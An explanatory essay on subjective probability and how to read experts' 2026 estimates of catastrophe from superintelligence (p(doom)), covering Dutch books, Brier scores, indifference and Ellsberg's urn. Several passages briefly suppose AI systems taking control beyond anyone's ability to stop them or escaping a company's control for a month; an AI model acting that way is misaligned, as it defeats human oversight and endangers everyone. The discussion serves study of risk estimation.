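# Subjective probability and the odds of superintelligence outcomes

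## What it means to say that no one knows the odds

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. No such system exists yet, but the leading AI companies are working towards one, and people who know the field well disagree about whether humanity would survive its arrival. Estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from well under 1% to over 95%. Researchers informally use the term p(doom) for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. Quite a few people who state a p(doom) also say that nobody knows how to estimate it.

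Transformative AI is a related term with a lower threshold. It means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it is superintelligent. A forecast that transformative AI will arrive by some year is therefore not a forecast of superintelligence, and neither kind of forecast is a forecast of disaster.

### The statements of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), publicly supported him. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within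 the next decade". CBS News, in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, also quoted him admitting that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

Victoria Derbyshire of the BBC programme Newsnight asked Geoffrey Hinton whether he, too, put the odds that AI could wipe out humanity in the next ten years above one in ten. Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, answered that people had never before created beings that might soon be smarter than themselves. According to NDTV Profit's *10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable* (2026), he said "Nobody knows how to estimate it" and, in the same answer, called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate". NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reported that he also thought it would be "very foolish" to put the risk as low as 1%.

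In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave a higher estimate of about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI, and added that he was not claiming precision. He explained how he reached the figure in remarks to the Daily Express that Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества* reported in Russian. Some years ago he had settled on a range of 10% to 90% and felt unable to narrow it. He later decided that the honest thing was to take the average.

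Hinton and Irving both profess ignorance, yet each gives a probability. Whether they contradict themselves depends on what "probability" means and what exactly they say nobody knows.

### Three meanings of probability

Probability can mean a frequency. An insurer who says that a driver of 20 has a 5% chance of a claim this year means that about 5 in 100 such drivers made one each year in the past. Probability can also mean a physical chance, a tendency of the thing itself. A radioactive atom has a 50% chance of decaying within its half-life, even if it is the only atom of its kind anyone ever makes. Finally, probability can mean a credence, or subjective probability, which is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person expects something, given what they know.

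Catastrophe from superintelligence has no frequency, because nobody has built a superintelligence. It may have a physical chance, but no accepted theory gives its value, so only credence is left. Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board and former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, made this point at the start of a lecture series. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he said that he knew of no quantitative model that yields the number and that there is no reference class, meaning a set of past cases from which to take a base rate. Before giving his own figure, he said that any such figure "is an expression of someone's subjective opinion".

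If p(doom) is a credence, it is a little odd to say "nobody knows p(doom)", because a person can usually find out roughly what their own credence is. For instance, they can ask whether they would rather bet on the event or on drawing a red ball from an urn where one ball in ten is red. But they cannot look up whether that credence deserves any trust.

A second distinction, independent of the first, is between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Uncertainty about a fair coin toss is aleatoric before the coin lands and epistemic once it has landed under someone's hand, but a sensible person gives heads 50% both times. Evidence can affect the two kinds differently. If a coin has either two heads or two tails, with nothing to show which, the right credence in heads on the first toss is also 50%. After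 one toss, the credence in heads on the next toss jumps to 0 or 100%, whereas for a fair coin it stays at 50%.

Much of the uncertainty about superintelligence looks epistemic. For example, we don't know whether present training methods would give a far more capable system the goals its makers intended, but that question presumably has an answer, which depends on how those methods work. Other parts of the uncertainty are closer to chance, such as who holds office in the critical years or whether a small accident happens early enough to serve as a warning.

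Irving's average is a way of folding the epistemic part into one number. If *p* is the unknown chance and *f(p)* is the weight a person gives to each possible value of it, the credence in the event itself is the weighted mean:

credence = ∫ *p* · *f(p)* d*p*

Equal weight on every value from 10% to 90% gives a mean of 50%, but the average depends on the weights as well as the range. For a range of 1% to 50%, the midpoint is about 25%, while someone who thinks in odds and takes the geometric mean of 1:99 and 1:1 gets about 9%. Irving's range is symmetrical, so both methods give 50%. He also told the Express that he did not expect the figure to leave the range of 10% to 90% before humanity has either survived or failed to, so on his view the uncertainty can be resolved, but only too late.

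A speaker may also offer a number without quite meaning it as a credence. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, objected in September that Hinton's figure has no basis in science or research. Hinton replied in the Guardian that he was not making a prediction but conveying that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening, and said that nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of overturning. (DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* covered the exchange in Chinese.) Axios similarly described a 10% p(doom), inside a laboratory, as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. A number used this way is more a warning than a measurement, so 10% and 20% may mean much the same thing.

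### Which event, by when, and on what condition

p(doom) doesn't refer to a fixed event, so comparing two people's numbers can't show whether they agree. Some speakers use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) pointed out. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines the outcomes more carefully. It calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves recovery possible, and existential when humanity either dies out or can never recover its potential, for example under a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove.

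Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so a consistent person's probability for existential catastrophe can't be lower than their probability for extinction, and may be much higher. A table that lists p(doom) for Hubinger, Christiano and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares the probabilities of three different events. Hubinger's number is the probability that all humans die. Christiano's is the probability of a takeover, in which AI systems are in control and no person or government can stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely, but not certain, that many people would die in a takeover. Amodei told Axios there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which is a broader category still.

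Small differences in wording can change what an estimate means. Derbyshire asked about the chance that AI *could* kill all humans. Read literally, that is the chance that AI becomes able to do so, which is at least as high as the chance that it does. Hubinger's "could" is ambiguous in the same way, though most listeners surely took both to mean "will". His ">10%" is also a lower bound, compatible with 11% and with 60%, whereas Hinton endorsed a single figure of 10%.

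The meaning of a probability also depends on its deadline. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, quote two earlier figures from Hinton for "the existential threat": 10% within 20 years, and more than 50% with no date attached. On Newsnight he accepted 10% within a decade, and to the Guardian he gave 10% to 20% over the coming decades. If we assume, for illustration, that the risk is the same every year, 10% within 20 years is only about 5% within ten, and 10% within ten years is about 19% within 20. The same "10%" can therefore mean nearly twice the risk if the deadline is shorter. At the higher yearly rate, the risk would pass 50% after some 66 years, so even the figure without a date need not conflict with the others. Hinton says that his sense of the timing has changed. Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026) reported from the same interview that he used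 to think in terms of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or fewer.

Deadlines also change when forecasts are repeated. The opening summary of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives a more than 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity "this decade", but the article itself quotes Hubinger as saying "within the next decade". This shortens the period from ten years to about four without changing the probability. The summary seems to have combined Hubinger's number with the deadline from Coxon, who had written of the end of the decade and given no percentage.

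The condition attached to a number probably matters most of all. Bensinger and colleagues, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, say that *if* researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is extinction. That sentence is silent on how likely anyone is to build it. Hubinger's figure covers both steps. Present chatbots pose a low extinction risk, he explained in a follow-up that International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quoted, and his worry is superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves. Writing S for "someone builds superintelligence within the decade", the two kinds of number fit together like this:

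P(doom) = P(S) × P(doom | S) + P(not S) × P(doom | not S)

If the last term is small enough to ignore, someone who thinks superintelligence is 12% likely to arrive within the decade and 90% likely to be fatal if it does arrives at a total risk of about 11%. So does someone who thinks it is 90% likely to arrive and 12% likely to be fatal. Both could have signed Hubinger's post, even though they disagree about how soon superintelligence will arrive and whether people would probably survive it.

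Forecasters also make different assumptions about what governments will do. In *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Mattila writes that David Krueger, who helped set up the UK institute where Irving later worked, considers extinction "more likely than not" unless governments worldwide change course. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction within ten years at one in three and immediately added that it depends on what people do next, according to NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years*. Christiano would expect something like a coin flip if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes the real figure is much lower, because he does not expect them to take the very fastest path, but he still calls the risk exceptionally high under realistic policy responses. His coin flip is conditional on the fastest path, while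 Irving's 50% seems to average over whatever governments and companies might do.

A p(doom) estimate differs from a weather forecast because it can affect the outcome it predicts. People state these estimates partly to persuade others to reduce the risk, and if they succeed, their estimates will look too high.

### Four readings of "no one knows"

Once a speaker has fixed the event, the deadline and the conditions, "no one knows the odds" can still make at least four different claims:

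- No observed frequency and no tested theory fixes the number.
- Experts do not agree on the number.
- Nobody has shown any estimate of it to be reliable.
- Nobody may rationally hold such a number, or act on it.

Christiano makes the claim about frequency and theory when he discusses models and reference classes, and Huang makes it when he calls Hinton's figure unscientific. The claim is about where a number could come from, not whether people agree on one. Surgeons planning the first operation of its kind have no frequency to consult, but they may all say 80%. People can also keep disagreeing when the frequency is on record, if half of them have never read the records.

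Experts disagree widely about the probability of AI doom. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has put it at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust"; Axios quotes both. Some of this disagreement may only be apparent, because people may be estimating different events with different deadlines, but some would surely remain if they all used the same definition. Even if every expert switched to 10% tomorrow without new evidence, that estimate would have no better foundation than it has today.

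Reliability depends on track record. A bookmaker can have a good record on elections, each of which happens only once, without a tested theory of any of them, if about 70% of the candidates given a 70% chance won. So an estimate can be trustworthy even when no frequency exists for the particular event. It is harder to construct a case where a tested theory fixes the number but the estimate is unreliable, since anyone who used the theory would be as reliable as the theory itself. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to grade the forecasts. If the deadline passes safely, that outcome favours a forecaster who gave extinction a 10% chance over one who gave it 90% by nine to one (0.9 against 0.1), but it favours 1% over 10% by only 1.1 to one. Survival could therefore be strong evidence against the most pessimistic forecasts, but it would hardly help to choose among the rest.

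The remaining claim is about what a person ought to do given the evidence, which the other three describe. It follows from them only if one also assumes that a person needs a measured frequency, a consensus, or a proven record before holding a probability or using it. Those who reject this premise can accept all three descriptive claims and still state credences, which is more or less what Irving does. Those who accept some version of it may conclude that such numbers should not inform policy, and they could do so even if the experts agreed, on the ground that the experts had merely copied one another.

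In practice, few people follow the prohibition strictly. Hinton told CNN, in a remark reprinted by Axios, that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", but he considers an estimate of 1% foolish. That judgement makes sense only if some guesses are worse than others. LeCun also calls any estimate a wild guess, but he ranks the danger below nuclear war. The mathematician Timothy Gowers comes closer to abstaining. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he takes the risk seriously but says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position on it. He still thinks that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the effort would surely be worthwhile, because the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. He can calculate that figure from the size of the reduction and the number of people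 alive, without estimating p(doom).

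## Arguments for putting a number on a one-off event

The theory behind numbers like Irving's is about a century old. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, set it out in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently developed a similar view in *La prévision* (1937). Both took probability to be credence and thought that a person's choices reveal it.

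### Credence as a price

De Finetti imagined a ticket that pays a fixed sum if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A person's credence in the event is the price, as a fraction of that sum, at which they would be just as willing to buy the ticket as to sell it. If your price is $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow, your credence in rain is 0.3. The same price has to apply to buying and selling because someone who knew they would be buying would name a low price, and someone who knew they would be selling a high one.

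The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes problems with this definition. A person may refuse to trade at all, or may buy at $20 but sell only at $40, so no single price exists. Money also distorts the measurement, since $100 means more to a poor person than to a rich one. De Finetti suggested keeping the stakes small, but Ramsey had already noticed that people may not bother to bet carefully when little is at stake.

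Ramsey's own method measures how much a person values the outcomes along with their credences. It begins with an event the person doesn't care about in itself, such as the toss of a coin. Suppose they prefer a holiday to a free lunch, but don't mind whether they get the holiday on heads and the lunch on tails or the other way round. Then they must regard heads and tails as equally likely. With that 50% event as a tool, Ramsey could put numbers on the values of other outcomes, and with those values he could measure other credences. If a person is indifferent between getting A for certain and a gamble that gives B if X happens and C if it doesn't, then

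P(X) = (*u*(A) − *u*(C)) / (*u*(B) − *u*(C))

where *u* is the value the person puts on an outcome. When C is worth 0, A is worth 10 and B is worth 100, the credence in X is 0.1.

The American statistician Leonard Savage gave the theory its standard form in 1954. He listed conditions that consistent preferences must meet, for example that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. He then proved that anyone who meets all the conditions chooses as if they had exactly one set of probabilities and were maximising expected value, even if they never think in numbers. Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

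### A guaranteed loss

If credences are treated as betting prices, some combinations of them are plainly a mistake. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.2 to an AI disaster that kills at least 1,000 people by 2030, and 0.7 to there being no such disaster. They would then consider $20 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the disaster happens, and $70 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it doesn't. If they sell one of each to a bookmaker, they collect $90 but must pay out $100, because exactly one ticket will win. They are certain to lose $10, even though each sale seemed fair to them. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

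If the credences had been 0.2 and 0.9, the bookmaker would have sold the two tickets instead, for $110, and paid out $100. The bookmaker can guarantee a profit unless the two numbers add up to exactly 1. A similar trick works on someone who gives extinction 10% and existential catastrophe, which includes extinction, only 5%. The bookmaker sells them the extinction ticket for $10, buys the catastrophe ticket from them for $5, and makes at least $5 whatever happens.

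The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general result that anyone whose betting prices break the basic rules of probability is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees them a loss. The rules are that no probability is negative, that a logical certainty has probability 1, and that the probabilities of incompatible events add. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that no finite set of bets can guarantee a loss for someone whose prices obey the rules. Credences that obey the rules are called coherent.

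How much this proves is disputed. The person in the example can avoid the loss by refusing to bet, or may never meet a clever bookmaker. The philosopher Alan Hájek also pointed out that the same faulty prices would guarantee a *gain* to anyone on the opposite side of each bet, which he called a "Czech book". His repair is to assume that people accept bets that look better than fair as well as bets that look exactly fair. It seems more sensible to treat the loss as a symptom of pricing the same thing in two ways. Holding both tickets is the same as holding $100, but the seller values the pair at $90.

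A Dutch book can show that someone's probabilities are inconsistent, but not whether they are accurate or which of them to change. Someone who gives an event a 0.2 chance of happening and a 0.7 chance of not happening can avoid a guaranteed loss by changing the numbers to 0.2 and 0.8, but also by changing them to 0.999 and 0.001.

### Scoring rules

A forecaster can also be judged by a penalty for inaccuracy, without any betting. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. For a forecaster whose real credence in the AI disaster is 0.1, the penalties look like this:

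| Stated probability | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecaster expects to do best by telling the truth. This holds for any credence *p* and any stated probability *r*, because the expected penalty works out as

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

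The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when *r* equals *p*. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. The squaring matters because if the penalty were the absolute difference, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.18 for saying 0.1 and only 0.10 for saying 0, and so would do better by exaggerating.

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters an incentive to report their real credence, even when that credence is foolish. Someone who wrongly feels 90% sure of a disaster expects to score best by saying 90%. Only outcomes, preferably many, can show that the forecaster was overconfident. The Brier score also penalizes misreporting fairly lightly when probabilities are near zero. Saying 1% when one's real credence is 10% adds only 0.0081 to the expected penalty, although the difference between those two risks could matter enormously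 to a government.

Scoring gives another argument for coherence. The credences of 0.2 and 0.7 get a total penalty of 1.13 if the disaster happens and 0.13 if it doesn't. Raising both by 0.05, to 0.25 and 0.75, lowers the total in both cases, to 1.125 and 0.125. The philosopher James Joyce, extending a theorem of de Finetti's, proved in 1998 that for any incoherent credences there are coherent ones that are closer to the truth however things turn out. Unlike the Dutch book argument, this one doesn't need anyone to bet.

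### Alexander's defence

The blogger Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) argues for one-off probabilities from ordinary usage. In his example, experts find that all the rockets planned for a Mars landing are fatally flawed, and their leader reports that people probably won't land there by 2050. Nobody would object that Mars landings have no frequency. But "very unlikely" could describe reaching either Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050, though the second is far less likely, and space agencies would plan differently for a 5% chance and a 25% chance. Percentages express the same kind of judgment more precisely.

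Alexander answers the complaint that a number implies more knowledge than the speaker has by saying that a probability isn't meant to measure knowledge. He too uses the example of two coins, one fair and one with an unknown bias, that both get 50%. Likewise, he answers "no" when asked whether vaccines cause autism and when asked whether drinking monkey blood does, although dozens of good studies support the first answer and nobody has studied the second question. The answer alone doesn't show how much work went into it, so a listener who wants to know has to ask.

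Alexander's most substantial argument concerns Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record. If they say that a president has a 17% chance of impeachment, an oil trader who uses that figure will do better in the long run than one who uses 38% or a random number. The figure also rises and falls sensibly with the news. Alexander thinks that a number which behaves in every way like the probability of an event should be called its probability. Anyone with a metaphysical objection can call it a "shmrobability" and use it in exactly the same way. He estimates a 20% chance that AI destroys all humans before 2100.

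The argument from vocabulary is sound, but it shows only that a number expresses an opinion more clearly than an adverb does. The Samotsvety argument, like a bookmaker's good record on elections, also suggests that one-off events can have useful probabilities. But it does not show that the 20% is as useful as the 17%. *Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay against p(doom), points out that forecasters earn their reputation on questions that resolve soon, resemble earlier cases and allow them to correct their mistakes. A forecast of human extinction has none of these advantages. Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about impeachment, but thinks a lightly held opinion is still best stated as a number.

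The Cosmos Institute's essay also objects to the word "shmrobability". It argues that the number is either a rough guide, which people should stop multiplying by the value of the future, or a serious input to policy, which has to meet the standards for one. This seems too strict. A planner can put a rough number into a calculation, then try half and twice that number to see whether the decision changes. But the objection applies to anyone who calls 20% a manner of speaking when challenged and then treats it as exact in a budget.

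### The odds implied by a choice

People who decline to give a number still have to act. In *On the Probability Concept* (1933), de Finetti began from the observation that everyone makes conjectures and uses their probability to guide their actions. Ramsey thought that every decision is, in a sense, a bet.

Suppose a minister can spend $1 billion on a measure that would certainly prevent a disaster costing $100 billion. If she cares only about expected cost, she should pay when the disaster's probability is above 1%. By declining, she acts as if the probability were below 1%, even if she says she has no idea what it is. If the measure worked only half the time, the threshold would be 2%. A single choice gives only a bound, but several choices can narrow the range. If she refuses to pay $1 billion for certain protection but would pay $500 million, her implied probability is between 0.5% and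 1%.

Gowers avoids estimating p(doom), but his calculation of the lives saved by lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points makes sense only if p(doom) is at least 0.1%, because a smaller risk can't be lowered by that much.

Inferring odds from choices is less reliable than it looks, though. The minister may have turned the measure down because she doubted it would work, or because she thought the disaster would cost less, and an observer who sees only her decision can't tell these reasons apart. She may also be inconsistent. If she later pays $3 billion for identical protection against an identical risk, no single probability fits both decisions. Savage's theorem covers only people whose preferences meet his conditions, and critics add that even those preferences can be described without probabilities.

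Some critics reject the idea that choosing is a form of betting. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* recommends proposing several courses of action, criticising each as hard as the importance of the decision warrants, and taking the one that best survives. People do decide this way, without needing a credence in mind. But the course they choose will be a good one only if the probability is on the right side of some threshold. The argument from choice therefore doesn't prove that everyone has an implicit p(doom). It works better against the idea that a person who refuses to estimate the risk has avoided taking a position on it.

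### What a single outcome can show

An essay from the Cosmos Institute argues that no outcome could show a p(doom) of 30% to be wrong. If AI goes well, the forecaster can point to the 70% chance they gave that outcome, and if it goes badly, they can point to the 30%. The essay contrasts this with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who calculated from parish records in 1662 that about 36 in 100 children died before the age of six. If he had doubled the figure, the records would have shown that it was wrong.

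However, no single outcome can refute a probability strictly between 0 and 1, whether it concerns a coin or superintelligence. A fair coin can land heads ten times in a row. Such a run counts against the coin's fairness only because a coin biased towards heads would produce it more often. A single outcome can count for or against a forecast in the same way, though usually more weakly. Graunt's records don't settle a particular child's probability of dying either. That probability may depend on whether she is counted among London children, healthy children or merchants' daughters, because each class may have a different death rate. Hájek calls this the reference class problem and argues that it affects every interpretation of probability.

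Richard von Mises, who defined probability as the frequency in an infinite series, concluded that "probability of death" has no meaning for a single person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that by his definition it has no meaning for a million people either, since a million is not infinite. Yet life insurance relies on probabilities of death for finite groups, and few people would give it up because those groups are not infinite.

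Still, nobody can rerun the arrival of superintelligence the way one can keep tossing a coin. The usual answer is to test forecasters on nearer events that bear on the distant one. Imagine an optimist and a pessimist who agree that a company losing control of an AI system for a month would be a bad sign. The pessimist gives this a 60% chance by 2030 and the optimist 2%. If it doesn't happen, the pessimist's Brier penalty is 0.36 and the optimist's is 0.0004. This tests part of each worldview, but not the inference from a month's loss of control to human extinction. The Cosmos Institute's essay makes a similar point with Covid. Epidemiologists could estimate the death rate from hospital figures because they had models connecting the two, and actual deaths tested those models. No tested model connects the behaviour of today's AI systems with extinction, so this part of the objection remains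 unanswered.

### Bets that nobody can collect

During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. A ticket that pays $100 if everyone dies is worth nothing to its owner, who would not be alive to spend the money. This is true whether the chance is 1% or 90%, so the price someone would pay for the ticket doesn't measure their credence.

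Defenders of the betting definition reply that a credence corresponds to the odds a person considers fair to both sides, whether or not they would take the bet. This preserves the definition, but we can no longer learn someone's credence by watching them trade. Ramsey's approach suggests a better test, in which the stakes are outcomes people care about rather than winnings they must survive to collect. In one such test, you can cancel one of two threats. The first is extinction by AI within ten years. The second is a machine that will draw a ball from an urn of 100 in ten years' time and kill everyone if the ball is red. If you would rather cancel the AI threat when the urn holds 5 red balls, but the machine when it holds 20, your credence in extinction by AI lies between 5% and 20%.

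People can bet real money on human extinction if the pessimist is paid first. The optimist pays $100 today, and the pessimist pays back a larger sum if humanity is still here on an agreed date. Leaving interest aside, a pessimist with credence *p* in extinction breaks even by repaying 100/(1 − *p*) dollars. That is $2,000 for a credence of 95%, $111 for 10% and $101 for 1%. Over ten years, ordinary interest and doubts about repayment would outweigh the difference between the last two, so such bets can reveal the most extreme views but can hardly distinguish between moderate ones.

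Scoring has the same problem. If a forecaster is scored only when people survive, someone with a real credence of 0.1 in extinction expects a penalty of 0.9*r*² for stating *r*, which is lowest when *r* is zero. The Brier score is proper only if someone will be there to record either outcome, so it can encourage honest forecasts of a disaster that kills 1,000 people, but not of human extinction.

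### The freedom to start anywhere

The most permissive followers of de Finetti require only that a person's credences be coherent and that the person update them by conditioning. Conditioning means that after learning some evidence, a person adopts the credence they previously had on the assumption of that evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone can meet both requirements and still be certain of something crazy. A p(doom) of 95% and one of 50% can therefore both be coherent, and the Cosmos Institute concludes that nobody can settle which is right.

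The Institute's essay goes a little too far, because shared evidence can bring people together if they agree on what it means. Suppose one person starts at 1% and another at 50%, and both learn something they consider ten times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. They move to about 9% and 91%, so the gap widens at first. After three independent pieces of such evidence, they are at 91% and 99.9%. Only someone who started at exactly zero never moves, which is why many philosophers also require that anything possible get some probability above zero. The essay calls the 0% it attributes to the investor Marc Andreessen a logical impossibility, but coherence allows it and only this further requirement rules it out.

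Other proposed requirements tie credences to the world. Ramsey suggested that someone who habitually judges yellow toadstools unwholesome should believe that a given one is unwholesome to a degree equal to the proportion of yellow toadstools that actually are. Another common rule is to defer to experts, as most of us do when a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain. But superintelligence has no past cases to count, and the experts contradict one another. Worse, they disagree about what the evidence means, so the convergence in the example may not happen. Subjective probability gives them a clear way to state their disagreement and some rules for changing their minds, but it doesn't tell them which probabilities to start with.

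### Why "I have no idea" doesn't mean 50%

Alexander writes that someone with zero knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. The podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* calls his use of that figure insane. The figure is based on the principle of indifference. In *The Principle of Indifference*, Gilboa (2013) states that if there are *n* possible outcomes and no reason to think one more likely than another, each gets a probability of 1/*n*. Gilboa considers the principle quite appropriate for dice and cards but warns that it needs great care elsewhere.

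Giving every outcome the same probability makes the answer depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If either everyone dies or someone survives, extinction gets one half. If we split survival into a future that people control and one that AI controls, extinction gets one third. If we instead leave survival whole and split extinction into death by engineered disease and death by other means, extinction gets two thirds. The probability changes even though we have learned nothing new. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question doesn't help either. Someone who did so for extinction, AI control and human control would accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, by paying $150 for three tickets, exactly one of which pays $100.

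Quantities that vary continuously cause the same problem. In a standard example, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and we know nothing else about their sizes. If we treat all side lengths as equally likely, the probability that a cube's side is at most half a foot is 1/2. If we treat all face areas as equally likely, that probability is 1/4, and if we treat all volumes as equally likely, it is 1/8. In the same way, someone who treats all durations of an AI takeover as equally likely will get different answers from someone who treats all speeds as equally likely.

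Alexander gives an example in which 50% does seem right. An unknown process, perhaps a roulette wheel or an election, has two sets of outcomes, and someone has arbitrarily labelled one "heads" and the other "tails" without saying which is which. The 50% is justified because we know the labels could just as well have been swapped. Nobody assigned the labels "extinction" and "survival" arbitrarily, so that justification doesn't apply to them.

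He doesn't recommend 50% for AI. He says that people who find the figure absurd do so because they know quite a lot, most importantly that most technologies don't destroy the world, though AI is more likely to than a new way of cracking walnuts. Complete ignorance may never occur outside artificial examples. Many critics of the principle of indifference think that if it did, the honest response would be to give the whole range from 0 to 1, or no probability at all.

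## Arguments for ranges, evidence scores or no number

In 1921 two economists published books that cast doubt on whether every uncertain event has a usable probability. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*, the American Frank Knight used "risk" only for cases where people know the probabilities. A champagne maker can't tell which bottles will burst, but knows roughly what share of them will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Someone who builds a factory for an entirely new product has no comparable figure. Knight called this second situation "uncertainty" and thought profit was the reward for facing it. Economists now speak of Knightian uncertainty, or ambiguity, when people may be able to list the possible outcomes but have no well-founded probabilities for them.

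The arrival of superintelligence is uncertain in Knight's sense, since there are no past cases to count. Knight observed that people in the factory owner's position still form the best estimate they can, and also judge how far to trust it. On his account, Hubinger or Irving can state a number, but it seems incomplete without some indication of how far to trust it.

### The weight of the evidence

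The other book was *A Treatise on Probability* by John Maynard Keynes. He noticed that new evidence can raise or lower the probability of a claim, but either way it adds to the amount of evidence the probability rests on. He called this amount the weight of the argument.

An example with three tennis matches, devised by the Swedish philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin and retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, shows why the weight of evidence matters. In the first match, you know that the players are equally good. In the second, you have never heard of either player. In the third, you have heard that one player is far better, but not which one. You would probably give the player who serves first a 50% chance in all three, yet you know much more about the first match than the second. Someone who thinks that alignment will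 prove either easy or hopeless, and who averages the two to a p(doom) of 50%, is in the same position as someone predicting the third match.

Defenders of single numbers reply that the weight of evidence behind a credence is reflected in how far new evidence would move it. If you start by regarding every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, your credence in heads is 50%, and a single toss that lands heads raises it to 67%. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, your credence is again 50%, but one more head raises it only to 50.5%. Similarly, someone who gives a p(doom) of 10% could also say what news would double it. This would be useful, but few people who publish a p(doom) do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) objects that this reply can't justify preferring to bet on a familiar coin over an untested one, since your credence in heads on a single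 toss is 50% for both.

Keynes also doubted that all probabilities have numerical values. He thought we can sometimes say which of two claims is more probable without being able to measure either, and that some pairs can't even be ranked. On this view, LeCun can call doom less likely than nuclear war and dismiss every numerical estimate of doom without contradicting himself.

In a 1937 article, Keynes gave examples of what he meant by uncertainty: the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the position of private owners of wealth in the society of 1970. He wrote that there was no scientific basis for calculating any probability of these, and that "We simply do not know." He added that people still have to act, so they behave as if they had done the calculation.

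### Ellsberg's urn

Keynes and Knight relied on examples and intuition. Daniel Ellsberg, an American economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, found a way to turn the intuition into a choice that no single probability can explain. In Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion that nobody has told you. Someone draws one ball, and you choose between bets that pay as follows:

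| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| On red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| On black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| On red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| On black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people choose the bet on red over the bet on black, because they know that red wins one time in three. Most choose black or yellow over red or yellow, because they know that black or yellow wins two times in three. If someone has credences *r*, *b* and *y* in the three colours, and prefers red to black because they expect to win more often, then *r* > *b*. If they prefer black or yellow to red or yellow for the same reason, then *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, and so *b* > *r*. No numbers satisfy both conditions. Differences in how much people value $100 can't remove the conflict, because every bet has the same two prizes.

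The choices break one of Savage's conditions, the sure-thing principle. It requires that a choice between two bets not depend on the amount they pay in cases where both pay the same. Within each pair, both bets pay the same if the ball is yellow, so changing that payment from $0 to $100 should not affect the choice.

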